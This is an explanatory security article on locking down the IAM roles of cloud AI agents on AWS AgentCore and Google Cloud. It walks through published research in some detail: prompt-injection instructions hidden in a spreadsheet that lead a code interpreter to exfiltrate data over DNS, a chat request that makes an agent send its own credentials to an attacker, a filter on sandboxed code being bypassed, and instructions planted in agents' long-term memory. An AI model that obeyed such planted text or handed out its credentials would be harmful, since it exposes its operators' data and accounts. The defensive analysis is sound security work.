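An agent has to write logs but rarely has to read them, and reading and writing are separate actions in IAM. Logs often name the tables, functions and storage buckets that an application uses, so an attacker who can read the logs learns what else is in the account. AgentCore also logs the text of commands that people run through its command interface, including any password an engineer types into one.

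CloudTrail, AWS's record of requests to its services, can store the session identifier of each call to an agent alongside the caller's identity. Unless the shop's website checks who owns each session, an attacker could use these identifiers to join customers' conversations. The support agent's role should therefore let it write to its own log group but not read any logs.

Permissions whose names begin with List, Describe or Get can expose credentials and code, even though they change nothing. A developer who assumes they are harmless may grant them with a wildcard such as `lambda:Get*`. This wildcard allows `GetFunctionConfiguration`, which returns a Lambda function's environment variables and the name of its execution role. If the payment password is still in the refund function's variables, an attacker who controls the support agent could read it without running code in the refund function.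 The wildcard also allows `GetFunction`, which returns a temporary link for downloading the function's code.

According to AWS documentation, the equivalent call for an AgentCore agent returns its subnets and security groups. The response also shows whether the agent requires session tokens, which could help an attacker find the agents whose credentials are easiest to steal.

The support agent needs none of these permissions. Its code already contains the names of the orders table, the manuals bucket and the refund function, and its role needs to allow only the actions its tools perform on them. The policies that AWS's AgentCore command-line tool generates are a poor starting point, because AWS designed them for development and testing and says they grant broad access.

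### The code interpreter's role

A code interpreter can run without credentials. AWS's default interpreter includes the AWS command-line tool but no credentials for it to use, according to Sonrai Security. Customers can also create custom interpreters and attach an execution role, for example to let an agent analyze files in S3.

Sometimes the customer created the role for something else. The agent runtime, the code interpreter and the gateway, which connects agents to tools, all obtain roles under the same AgentCore service name, so a role with an ordinary trust policy for one will work for the others (BeyondTrust, 2026). A gateway may need to read stored passwords, but an interpreter that adds up refund totals does not, and the shop should give that interpreter no role at all. AWS also recommends naming the exact runtime in a role's trust policy where the customer knows it, which would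 stop an interpreter from using the runtime's role.

Some customers may have felt safe attaching a powerful role because of the interpreter's network settings. A custom interpreter can run in one of three modes: Public, with full internet access; VPC, which connects it to the customer's private network on AWS; or Sandbox, which AWS originally described as "complete isolation with no external access". Unit 42 says that users who trusted this description often attached roles they would never have given a public interpreter, but it gives no figures.

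Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* showed that an interpreter in Sandbox mode held usable credentials. The interpreter could read from S3 through Amazon's normal interface, so the researcher reasoned that it must have had the role's keys. AWS rejected code that mentioned the metadata service, but its filter matched only fixed strings and the researcher easily got past it. The code retrieved the keys and printed them as output, and the researcher then used them on another computer.

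The sandbox blocked every AWS service the researcher tried except S3, but the same keys worked from the other computer with services that the interpreter could not contact. Sandbox mode restricted the interpreter's connections but did not change the role's permissions.

The researcher already had permission to send code to the interpreter. An attacker without that permission would have to get the agent to run the code and then get the output back, perhaps through the chat.

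AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behavior and that customers are responsible for giving interpreters suitable roles. It did publish a documentation page in response, warning that any code in the microVM can obtain the credentials. AWS's position is defensible, since an interpreter that is supposed to use S3 needs credentials, but it is hard to reconcile with a filter whose only apparent purpose was to keep code from getting them.

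### DNS lookups from the sandbox

BeyondTrust and Unit 42 separately found that information could also leave the sandbox without passing through the chat. The sandbox blocked ordinary connections to the internet but still allowed lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. If code looks up a name that contains a stolen password, the lookup sends the password to whoever runs the name server for that domain. The reply can carry instructions back. This method is slow, but it works for credentials because they are short.

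Unit 42 found a link in the metadata service for uploading logs to an AWS-owned S3 bucket, and suspected that the microVM could reach the outside network. Using the link would require the microVM to look up S3's address, so the researchers tested whether it could look up other names too. AWS said the link was intended and allowed writes to only one place.

BeyondTrust demonstrated the full attack using a spreadsheet with instructions hidden in its data. When an agent read the file and wrote code to analyze it, the code followed the instructions and began contacting BeyondTrust's server through DNS. The researchers could then type commands and see the results. Using the interpreter's role, they listed the S3 buckets in their test account and copied out invented customer records, API keys and revenue figures. The attack depended on the model following the hidden instructions, which a newer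 or better-protected model might not do. BeyondTrust notes that a compromised package could start the same attack without the model's involvement, and the interpreter includes more than 270 third-party packages.

BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS on September 1, 2025. AWS deployed a fix on November 1, withdrew it within weeks and decided in December to change the documentation instead. Its public explanation was that the sandbox needs DNS to connect to S3. AWS rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. BeyondTrust published the research on March 16, 2026, and AWS closed the channel on April 15.

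AWS's documentation no longer describes Sandbox mode as completely isolated. *Resource management* says the mode has "limited external network access to AWS services" and mentions S3 but not DNS.

While the channel was still open, AWS recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted full isolation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo urged administrators to move interpreters with critical data to VPC mode immediately. Switching modes alone would not have stopped the DNS attack. Gebala (2026, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*) tested the modes on April 26, eleven days after the fix, in one account in Amazon's Frankfurt region.

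| Network mode | Can it look up outside names? | What can it connect to? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | The whole internet |
| Sandbox | No | S3 only, among the services tested |
| VPC without a DNS firewall | Yes | An AWS service with a private connection in the customer's network |
| VPC with a DNS firewall | No | The same AWS service |

The private network in the test had no route to the internet, but outside domain names still resolved because Amazon's DNS server, which every such network uses by default, answers queries for any name. The firewall that blocked these lookups is a separate AWS product that the customer has to set up with a list of permitted names.

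AWS's compliance rule *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* can miss this because it checks only the network mode. It fails custom interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode and passes those in VPC mode, so a customer could satisfy it by moving from a sandbox that blocks outside lookups to a private network that allows them.

Code can still get credentials in sandbox mode. In Gebala's test, the metadata service refused plain requests but issued a session token to code that requested one. According to Gebala, code in the sandbox could also still copy data to an attacker's S3 bucket if the execution role allows uploads there, though the test did not try this from end to end. The network settings can't block these uploads without also cutting the interpreter off from S3, so the customer has to block them in the role. A role that only allows downloads from the manuals bucket would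 prevent them.

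## What did researchers reach through default agent roles?

AWS and Google supply a default identity for agents, so a developer can get an agent working without first deciding which permissions it needs. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how far an attacker could get with these defaults. On both platforms, they reached data and code unrelated to the agent they started from.

### AgentCorruption

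Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, published the most complete of these tests on October 8, 2026. The attack, which it named AgentCorruption, started with one chat message and ended with access to every AgentCore agent in the same AWS account and region.

In *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers began by building a simple agent with Strands, an agent development kit, and giving it the kit's ready-made web-request tool. In the chat, they asked the agent to fetch its role's credentials from the metadata service and send them to the researchers' server, and it did. The same request worked on an agent with a shell tool. AgentCore's metadata service did not yet require a session token.

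According to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026), the researchers then copied the keys to their own computer and confirmed with AWS that the keys belonged to the agent's role. They sent all their later requests straight to AWS without using the agent, so a filter on its chat messages could not have stopped the rest of the attack.

The default execution role determined what the researchers could do next. Its permissions covered all AgentCore resources in the region, including those of other agents.

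| Permission in the default role | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| `logs:DescribeLogGroups` | Listed every agent and memory store in the region |
| Read access to every repository in the container registry | Downloaded other agents' images, including their source code |
| `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime` | Invoked internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| `ListActors`, `ListSessions` and `ListEvents` | Read users' private conversations with other agents |
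| `CreateEvent` and `DeleteEvent` | Changed conversation histories and long-term memories |
| `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` and `GetResourceApiKey` | Retrieved API keys and login secrets for connected services |

The first permission gave the researchers the identifiers of other agents and their memory stores, which they needed to use most of the other permissions.

Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop had kept this role for its support agent and added the tool that reads manufacturers' web pages. The shop also runs an internal agent that prepares supplier payments for its accounting staff. An attacker who got the support agent's keys could send the accounting agent a message, and the accounting agent would act on it under its own role, which allows actions the support agent's role does not. The attacker's reach, meaning everything a stolen credential gives access to directly or through other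 workloads, would therefore include anything the attacker could get the accounting agent to do.

The last row of the table shows how the damage could spread beyond AWS. The default role allowed the thief to retrieve the shop's keys for outside services, even if the shop had followed Amazon's advice and kept them in Secrets Manager or AgentCore Identity instead of in the agent's code. The thief could then use the keys outside AWS, where the role's limits don't apply.

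Changing memory gave the researchers the most lasting control. They wrote instructions into other agents' long-term memory to load a web page from the researchers' server before every answer and follow the instructions on it. An attacker could then change the agents' behavior at any time by editing the page. The planted instructions remained after the stolen keys expired, which happened within hours. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) adds that they made an agent forward its future conversations to the attacker. Users would have had little reason to suspect anything, since they were still talking to their company's own agent at its usual address. To end the attacker's control, a company would have to search the agents' memories as well as replace credentials.

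Spcnet.it recommends one role per agent, limited to the resources that the agent needs. The limit matters more than the number of roles. If ten agents have separate roles but each role grants access to every agent in the region, an attacker who steals one role's credentials can reach all ten.

### The starter toolkit's roles

Unit 42 had already found much the same problem in the roles that AWS's starter toolkit created. It reported the problem to AWS on November 17, 2025, over a month before Zenity's first report, and published it in April 2026 under the name "Agent God Mode".

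The toolkit's launch command sets up the agent's runtime, a memory store, a repository for its container image and an execution role. Several statements in the role's policy used a wildcard where they should have named the agent's own resource, so the role could download any image in the account, read or change any agent's memory, invoke any other agent and run code in any code interpreter.

Unit 42 started from an agent that an attacker had already compromised. To use the role's memory permissions against another agent, the attacker would need the identifier of that agent's memory store. The researchers used the compromised agent's role to obtain a login for the container registry and downloaded the other agent's image, which included a text file of settings containing the identifier. With the identifier, an attacker could copy the other agent's conversation history or add false entries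 to it.

The code interpreters offered another way to gain permissions, because each can have its own role. An attacker with the toolkit's role could list the account's interpreters, pick the one with the most powerful role and run code there. Mitigant, a cloud security company, lists the same wildcards in its blog post *AgentCore or AgentSore* and concludes that together they let any agent compromise any other.

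Unit 42 showed the image download and the recovered identifier step by step. For its claims about the interpreters and the calls to other agents, it relied on the policy's text. That text is good evidence of what AWS would have allowed, but weaker than Zenity's account of invoking other agents and reading their conversations.

Unit 42 assumed an initial compromise, while Zenity showed that a chat message could achieve one. Zenity found the identifiers in the list of logs, without having to open an image. It also retrieved stored secrets, which Unit 42 did not report doing. Only Unit 42 described the route through code interpreters.

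AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". After the report, AWS added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

A developer who read the page after that would have known to replace the role, but anyone who had already deployed an agent would have had to return to the documentation to find out, and the agent would have kept working normally in the meantime.

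### Who is responsible for the defaults?

AWS does not consider AgentCorruption a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson described the research as showing "expected and documented behavior". AWS also says that access from one customer's account to another requires explicit authorization, and it advises customers to apply least privilege to execution roles. On this view, a customer who leaves a broad role in place is responsible for what an attacker does with it.

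Zenity argues that "the isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level", because any tool that can send traffic out of the agent can reach the metadata service.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating an agent's access to its own credentials and the scope of those credentials as one problem. Zenity reported the two problems to AWS separately, and AWS handled them very differently.

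| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 17, 2025 | Unit 42 reports the starter toolkit's roles |
| December 25, 2025 | Zenity reports access to the metadata service |
| January 12, 2026 | Zenity reports the breadth of the default role |
| January 28, 2026 | AWS gives Unit 42 clarifications about its findings |
| February 14, 2026 | AgentCore begins requiring session tokens on newly deployed agents |
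| February 25, 2026 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the root cause; the default role is unchanged |
| April 12, 2026 | AWS closes Zenity's first report as "informative" |
| June 22, 2026 | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| September 29, 2026 | Zenity finds the role substantially restricted |
| October 8, 2026 | Zenity publishes AgentCorruption |

AWS has the better argument on the first problem. An agent can't work without credentials in its microVM, and AWS's documentation warned that any code there could read them. Zenity's phrase "isolation failure" fits the metadata service before February 2026 better than it fits the version that requires session tokens.

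AWS's position on the second problem is much weaker. Its default role let a support agent read every other agent's conversations, which no customer had asked for. AWS advises that a role should have no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent, and the default role broke that rule for any agent open to the public. The point about other customers' accounts is true but does little to help the shop, whose orders, conversations and secrets are all in its own account.

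The timeline also counts against AWS. It knew from Unit 42 in November 2025 that the toolkit's roles were too broad, and from Zenity in January that the default role was too. Zenity found the role unchanged more than five months after its report. By September 29, AWS had removed the permissions to invoke other agents, read private conversations and retrieve secrets from Secrets Manager, and had narrowed other permissions. These changes don't necessarily mean AWS admits fault, but if AgentCore still works without the removed permissions, an ordinary agent presumably never needed them.

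During those months, customers could have limited the damage by writing their own narrow roles. If an agent with such a role had sent its keys to an attacker, the customer would have lost control of only that agent and whatever it was allowed to reach. But customers would first have had to notice that the default role was dangerous, and defaults exist largely so that customers can start without studying permissions.

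Each company has a commercial interest. Zenity sells security software for AgentCore, Unit 42's parent company sells products that look for agents with too many permissions, and Amazon benefits when developers can deploy agents quickly. But the claim that the roles were too broad doesn't depend on trusting any of them, because AWS's statement to Unit 42 and its later changes both support it.

Zenity knows only that AWS restricted the default role sometime between June 22 and September 29. Its observation does not show whether AWS also changed roles already attached to customers' agents, so a customer with an older agent should check that agent's policy rather than assume AWS has fixed it.

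In the same period, AWS introduced an even broader default role, which role manager gives to new Lambda functions. The AgentCore restrictions therefore look like a correction to one product, and they don't show that AWS has stopped relying on customers to tighten broad roles later.

AWS may be moving toward separate identities for agents. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported on December 2, 2026 that AWS had previewed them at re:Invent, its annual conference. Separate identities would make it easier to see which agent did what, but they would limit an attacker only if each one started with few permissions. The starter toolkit already created an execution role during deployment, but the wildcards in the role's policy removed most of the benefit.

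### Google Cloud's default identity

In March 2026, Unit 42 published a similar test of Google Cloud's Agent Runtime, then called Vertex AI Agent Engine. By default, agents there ran under a service agent, the shared account that Google manages for each project.

For Unit 42's *Double Agents*, the researchers deployed a malicious agent. Whenever someone called it, one of its tools requested the service agent's credentials from Google's metadata service and returned them in the answer. This attacker needed much more initial access than Zenity's, because a stranger in a chat window cannot deploy an agent in someone else's project. An employee could, or an outsider with a stolen employee login. Unit 42 also warns that a developer might deploy a ready-made agent from the internet without knowing that it contains malicious code.

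An attacker with the credentials could list and read every Cloud Storage bucket in the customer's project. If the shop ran its support agent on Google Cloud, that would include the manuals, customers' photos of damaged goods and any database backups kept in the same project. Unit 42's heading for this finding refers to a "storage admin", which overstates the result, because the storage permissions Unit 42 lists allow someone to read files but not to change or delete them.

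The credentials also gave the researchers access to some of Google's own resources. They downloaded private container images that form the core of the agent service, which ordinary customer accounts could not open. They could also list other restricted images they had not known existed. In the Google-managed project that hosted their agent, they found the files used to build the agent, one of which contained the name of an internal Google storage bucket. They tried to open that bucket, but the service agent did not have permission.

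On AWS, Unit 42 and Zenity reached other resources belonging to the same customer. The Google test reached Google's own software, which no customer could have protected by writing a better role. Reading the software images could help an attacker look for flaws in a service that many customers use. Changing them would have been far worse, because other customers' agents might then have run the attacker's code. Google told Unit 42 that the service agent cannot alter its production images and that customers cannot override the controls that prevent this.

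A third finding concerned OAuth scopes, which limit the Google services that an access token can be used with. The agent's token had scopes for Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and the customer could not remove them. The service agent also needed permission to use those services, which it did not have by default, so the scopes alone did not give it access. Unit 42 still considers them a structural weakness, because they would not block access if an administrator later granted that permission.

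Google's service stored the agent's code in Python's pickle format, which can run commands when a program loads it. Someone able to alter the stored file might have been able to run code inside the agent each time it started. Unit 42 only read the file and did not test this.

Google changed its deployment process after the discovery, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. It also revised its documentation to explain which accounts the service uses and what they can access. It mainly advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account and grant that account only the permissions the agent needs.

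XM Cyber had described two other routes to Google's default identities in January 2026. In one, an attacker with permission to update an existing agent could add malicious code to a tool, and the code would collect the service agent's credentials when the agent used the tool. In the other, a user with view-only access to Ray on Vertex AI, a service that spreads Python programs over several machines, could open a shell with full control of the main machine and take a different service agent's credentials. Google replied that the services were working as intended, much as AWS had responded to AgentCorruption.

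The second route is more troubling because few administrators would expect view-only access to lead to full control of a machine. A careful administrator would already treat permission to update an agent as powerful, since it allows someone to change the agent's code.

One agent can endanger the rest even without a broad default role. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) describes an attack that began with a single permission to edit an agent. The compromised agent could then take over every other agent in a Google project.

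### Demonstrations and real attacks

Zenity attacked an agent it had built, and Unit 42 deployed its own malicious agent on Google Cloud. The day after Zenity published its findings, Spcnet.it reported no known use of AgentCorruption against a real customer. It also found no entry for the attack in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, which fits AWS's view that the behavior was not a flaw.

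Zenity's test shows what the default role allowed, but it gives little evidence of how many real agents were exposed. An attacker would have needed to find a publicly accessible agent that still had the default role and a tool that could reach the metadata service. The model also had to comply with the request. Zenity's simple agent did so when asked directly, but a company's agent might have had instructions or filters that made it refuse, at least on the first attempt.

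The lack of known attacks is only slightly reassuring. An attacker using the default role would have sent AWS valid keys and made only requests that the role allowed, so AWS would have had no failed login or blocked request to report. The attack would have shown up only as unusual activity, such as the shop's support agent calling the accounting agent.

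## How does a least-privilege role limit what stolen credentials can do?

Zenity's researchers could read other agents' conversations because the default role allowed it. If the role had allowed access to only one agent's conversations, AWS would have refused most of those read requests, even though the keys were valid.

### How AWS decides

AWS refuses a request unless a policy explicitly allows it, and an explicit Deny overrides any Allow. The default refusal does not apply to the root user, which is the account owner's login.

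AWS (2025) gives the order of the checks. AWS looks through all the applicable policies for a Deny and stops if it finds one. It then checks the organization's limits, any policy on the resource, the role's own policies, the role's permissions boundary and the session policy. A role session is one use of a role's temporary credentials. Within a single account, this formula gives its approximate permissions:

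E = (I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D

- E is the set of effective permissions, meaning what the session can actually do.
- I is what the role's own policies allow.
- B is the permissions boundary, a separate policy that sets the most the role can ever do.
- S is the session policy, which a program can supply when it assumes the role, to narrow that one session.
- O is the organization's limits. Service control policies cap what identities in an account may do, and resource control policies cap what anyone may do to the account's resources.
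- D is everything that any of these policies explicitly denies.

The symbol ∩ denotes what the sets have in common. Among these sets, only I grants permissions, and the others can only take them away. If the shop sets no boundary, or the agent's code supplies no session policy, that set is left out of the formula.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes a user whose boundary allows all actions in three services, including S3, but whose own policy allows only creating new users. The user can't do anything because the two policies have no allowed actions in common.

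The shop could use a permissions boundary to guard against its own mistakes. If a developer accidentally gives the support agent permission to create users, a boundary that allows only DynamoDB, S3, Lambda, AgentCore and Bedrock models keeps that permission from taking effect. If the agent's code also runs the orders tool under a session policy that allows only order lookups, that session cannot call the refund function.

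### Policies on the resource

The formula is approximate because some resources, such as buckets and secrets, can have their own policies that specify who may use them. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that within one account, permission from either the role or the resource is usually enough. Even after the shop removes access to a bucket from the support agent's role, the agent could still open the bucket if the bucket's policy allows that role.

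Whether a boundary or session policy limits such a grant depends on how the resource's policy identifies the agent.

| Whom the resource's policy names | Does the role's own policy have to allow the request? | Do the boundary and session policy limit the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| The role | No | Yes |
| One particular session of the role | No | No |
| Everyone, with a condition that selects the role | No | No |

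An explicit Deny overrides the grant in every row. AWS gives the example of a user whose boundary doesn't mention the secrets store. The user can still read a secret if the secret's own policy allows it, but cannot access a log bucket that the boundary explicitly denies. An explicit Deny is therefore safer than leaving secrets out of the boundary if the support agent must never read the payment password.

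Role trust policies and encryption key policies are stricter than other resource policies because they must themselves allow access, even when the caller's role already grants permission.

AgentCore now supports policies on runtimes, gateways and memory stores. AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* is inconsistent about whether such a policy can grant access on its own. One table shows that it can, but a later passage requires the caller's own policy to allow calls to a runtime as well. A customer who relies on either rule should test it. A Deny works under both, so the shop could protect its accounting agent with a policy that denies every caller except the accounting software.

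### Twenty agents and 120 resources

In a hypothetical example, a company runs twenty agents in one AWS region. Each agent has six resources of its own: a runtime, a memory store, a repository for its container image and three secrets. An attacker steals one agent's credentials.

| What the stolen role allows | Resources within direct reach | Resources within reach, including through another agent |
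|---|---|---|
| Access to every agent's resources in the region | 120 | 120 |
| Access to its own agent's resources | 6 | 6 |
| Access to its own agent's resources, and permission to invoke one other agent | 7 | At most 12 |

In the last row, the seventh resource is the other agent's runtime. That agent can use its own memory store, repository and secrets, so the attacker could reach as many as five more resources through it. The attacker may not get all of them, because the other agent might refuse the request or have no tool that reveals its secrets. The maximum of 12 assumes that the other agent has a narrow role and cannot invoke a third agent.

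Suppose instead that each agent may invoke the next one, and the twentieth may invoke the first. Each role still has a direct reach of 7, but an attacker who could get every agent to pass instructions along would have a path to all 120 resources. Someone who reviewed the roles one at a time would see only twenty narrow roles.

Counting resources also treats them as equally valuable. A single secret that opens the payment system could matter more than all twenty container images.

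### The support agent's role in two versions

A developer in a hurry might give the support agent this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Sid": "Orders", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "dynamodb:*", "Resource": "*" },
    { "Sid": "Manuals", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*" },
    { "Sid": "Refunds", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "lambda:*", "Resource": "*" },
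    { "Sid": "Secrets", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "secretsmanager:GetSecretValue", "Resource": "*" },
    { "Sid": "Image", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer", "ecr:BatchGetImage"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ecr:us-east-1:123456789012:repository/*" },
    { "Sid": "Memory", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock-agentcore:*",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:123456789012:memory/*" },
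    { "Sid": "Model", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:*::foundation-model/*" }
  ]
}
```

The policy is invented, but the wildcards in its image and model statements come from AWS's sample role for AgentCore, and those in its memory statement come from the starter toolkit's role, where Mitigant found them.

A narrow version names the actions that the agent's tools perform and the resources they use:

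```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Sid": "Orders", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "dynamodb:GetItem",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:us-east-1:123456789012:table/orders" },
    { "Sid": "Manuals", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-shop-manuals/*" },
    { "Sid": "Refunds", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
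      "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:123456789012:function:refund" },
    { "Sid": "Image", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer", "ecr:BatchGetImage"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ecr:us-east-1:123456789012:repository/support-agent" },
    { "Sid": "Memory", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["bedrock-agentcore:CreateEvent", "bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:123456789012:memory/support-EXAMPLE" },
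    { "Sid": "Model", "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "bedrock:InvokeModel",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1::foundation-model/EXAMPLE-MODEL" }
  ]
}
```

| Statement | What a thief can do with the broad role | What a thief can do with the narrow role |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Read, change or delete any DynamoDB table | Look up orders by number |
| Manuals | Read, replace or delete files in any bucket | Download manuals by file name |
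| Refunds | Call, rewrite or delete any Lambda function | Call the refund function |
| Secrets | Read any secret | Nothing, because the statement is gone |
| Image | Download any container image in the region | Download the support agent's own image |
| Memory | Read, alter or delete any agent's memory | Read the support agent's conversations and add to them |
| Model | Run any model available to the account, at the shop's expense | Run one model |

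The actions a role allows can matter as much as the resources it covers. `GetItem` returns one row for an order number that the caller supplies. The narrow role lacks `Query` and `Scan`, the permissions needed to search the table or read all of it. A thief could still try order numbers one after another, so the protection is weak if the shop numbers its orders in sequence.

The refund statement makes the largest difference. With `lambda:*`, a thief could replace the refund function's code and use the payment permissions in that function's role. With the narrow role, the thief can only send requests to the shop's code, and any refund limit in that code still applies.

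Both versions leave out the statements for logs, metrics and access to the image registry. Some of those need a wildcard. In AWS's sample role, the permissions to log in to the registry and to publish metrics both cover every resource, although a condition restricts the metrics to AgentCore's own category.

Other wildcards in the sample look avoidable. The sample lets an agent write to the log of any AgentCore runtime in the region, so a thief could plant false entries in another agent's log. It also includes `logs:DescribeLogGroups`, which Zenity used to get other agents' identifiers. And it lets the role obtain access tokens for any user identifier the caller supplies, without proof that the user has logged in. AWS advises production customers to deny this permission if their users already log in with signed tokens.

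BeyondTrust recommends starting from the sample and adding only what the agent calls. Customers who do this should also remove these permissions if the agent works without them.

### Separate roles and session policies

The shop's support and accounting agents should each have their own role. If they shared one, it would need the permissions of both, and a thief who compromised either agent would get them all.

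Role manager, the AWS feature that sets up roles automatically, can work against least privilege. According to AWS, it reuses an existing role if that role already matches the permissions a service needs, so two similar workloads may share one. When role manager is on, AgentCore attaches a role automatically, and a developer who wants a different one has to choose "Customize". Role manager records the source template on each role it creates, which helps a security team find and replace these roles.

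A boundary can keep developers' new roles within limits. In an AWS example, an administrator lets a colleague create users only if each has a particular boundary, and AWS refuses to create a user when the colleague forgets to attach it. The shop could set the same rule for agent roles. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a boundary on every agent role because the boundary still applies if someone later broadens the role's own policy.

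Session policies can separate the tools within one agent. For each tool call, the agent's code assumes a second role and supplies a session policy that covers only that tool. AWS recommends this for customers who write their own agent code, and suggests sessions of 15 to 60 minutes in its guidance on dynamic boundaries. Credentials stolen from the orders tool would work only for order lookups, and only until the session expired.

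Session policies offer much less protection against an attacker who can run code in the microVM. That attacker can get the execution role's keys from the metadata service and assume the second role again, this time without a session policy. The attacker could then do anything that both the second role and its boundary allow. The second role therefore needs narrow permissions of its own, and the execution role should be able to assume only that role.

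### Limits on where credentials work

A condition can make stolen credentials fail outside the shop's private network. This statement follows the pattern in AWS's documentation:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["dynamodb:*", "s3:*"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": { "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-12345678" },
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSService": "false" }
  }
}
```

The Deny statement applies when a request comes from outside the named network and no AWS service is making it on the shop's behalf. A thief who copied the keys to a laptop could not use them to read orders or manuals. The agent would have to run in VPC mode and reach DynamoDB and S3 through private connections, or the statement would block it too.

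An attacker running code inside the microVM would pass the test, since their requests would come from the right network. Google Cloud's certificate-bound tokens have the same limitation.

AWS also suggests conditions on the region, the resource's tags and the time of day. A region condition can stop a thief from using the credentials on resources in other regions. A time condition does little for a support agent that runs around the clock, and with other agents the thief may only have to wait for the permitted hours.

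### Separate accounts

Zenity's attack covered one AWS account and region. The shop could put its accounting agent in a second account, where the support agent's role would have no access unless that role allowed the call and a policy in the accounting agent's account accepted it. For an AgentCore agent, according to AWS, that account needs a policy on both the runtime and its endpoint, the address that receives the calls.

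If the two agents share an account, one careless wildcard in the support agent's role can give it access to the accounting agent, but that wildcard alone is not enough if they have separate accounts. Separate accounts give the shop more to manage, which is probably worthwhile for an agent that pays suppliers but harder to justify for each of twenty similar agents.

### Reach through other identities

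The formula leaves out permissions that a role can gain through other identities, so security reviewers have to check what further access each permission allows.

The most direct route to another role's permissions is `sts:AssumeRole`, which gives the caller temporary credentials for that role. If the support agent's role were allowed to assume any role, a thief with its credentials could assume every role whose trust policy accepted the support agent. Allowing it to assume only a few specific roles, or none, limits what the thief can reach this way.

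A thief can also pass a role to a new resource. `iam:PassRole` lets the caller choose which role a function, agent or code interpreter will run under. The permission does nothing on its own, but BeyondTrust describes how an attacker who can also create and run a code interpreter could give a new one a powerful role and send it code that uses that role. This takes more permissions than misusing an existing interpreter, but the attacker can choose any role that trusts AgentCore and that the policy lets them pass.

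Role names can affect what stolen credentials can do. According to AWS, the ready-made policy BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess lets its holder pass any role with "BedrockAgentCore" in its name. The default roles that the AgentCore console creates have such names. AWS intends the policy for people who build agents, and the shop should not attach it to an agent's execution role.

How much control a caller gains by invoking something with its own role depends on what it invokes. The refund function runs fixed code, so a caller can do only what that code allows. Another agent may follow the caller's instructions, within the limits of its tools. A code interpreter runs whatever code the caller sends, so permission to invoke one is close to having its role.

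Mitigant tested this with two agents in one account. It gave the attacking agent the starter toolkit's broad role and carried out all four attacks that the role's wildcards allow. Unit 42 had only inferred two of these, running code in an interpreter and invoking the other agent. The whole test took about four minutes, and the attack itself took less than one. Mitigant notes that running code in an interpreter helps an attacker only if the interpreter has a more powerful role.

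Sonrai Security wanted customers to be able to attach a policy to the interpreter that names its permitted callers. AWS has since added such policies for runtimes, gateways and memory stores, but its list of supported resources does not include code interpreters. Sonrai's alternative is a service control policy that denies access to everyone except one agent's role. Only the people who manage the whole organization can set that policy, so a developer who creates an interpreter usually cannot protect it this way.

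### Permission chains in real applications

Liu, Yang and colleagues searched ready-made serverless applications for indirect reach. They presented the study, *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. They assumed that an attacker already controlled one function, either as an insider or through a flaw in an internet-facing function, and looked for ways to take over the account from there.

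The tool first reads every execution role, picks out those with permissions that appear on published lists of dangerous permissions, and matches these roles to the functions that use them. It then builds a graph that links functions by possible takeovers, so each path through the graph is a possible attack.

The researchers used their own accounts to install 308 applications from AWS's official collection and all 55 from Alibaba Cloud's. They chose AWS applications that customers had deployed more than ten times and that defined their own access policies. The tool flagged 26 of the AWS applications and two of Alibaba's. Developers confirmed the problem in twelve of these 28, and five received entries in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. AWS had written seven of the twelve.

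| How the attacker extends control | Example | Confirmed applications |
|---|---|---|
| The function's own permissions lead to administrator access | A function in AWS's deployment framework could assume any role | 6 |
| The function takes over another function's more powerful role | A function in AWS's developer portal could create functions and pass roles to them | 3 |
| The attacker spreads to another account through shared code | A function in Coralogix's Lambda manager could reconfigure any function in the account | 3 |

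Six functions in the deployment framework shared a role that could assume any other role. The paper concludes that an attacker who controlled one of these functions could become an administrator. This would work only if an administrator role's trust policy allowed the function to assume it, but AWS confirmed the problem as a high-severity vulnerability.

The researchers then extended this attack to a second account. The attacker publishes a Lambda layer, a package of shared code that runs automatically when a function starts. If the Coralogix function in the second account uses the layer, the attacker's code can add the layer to every other function there, including the deployment framework's, and take over that account too.

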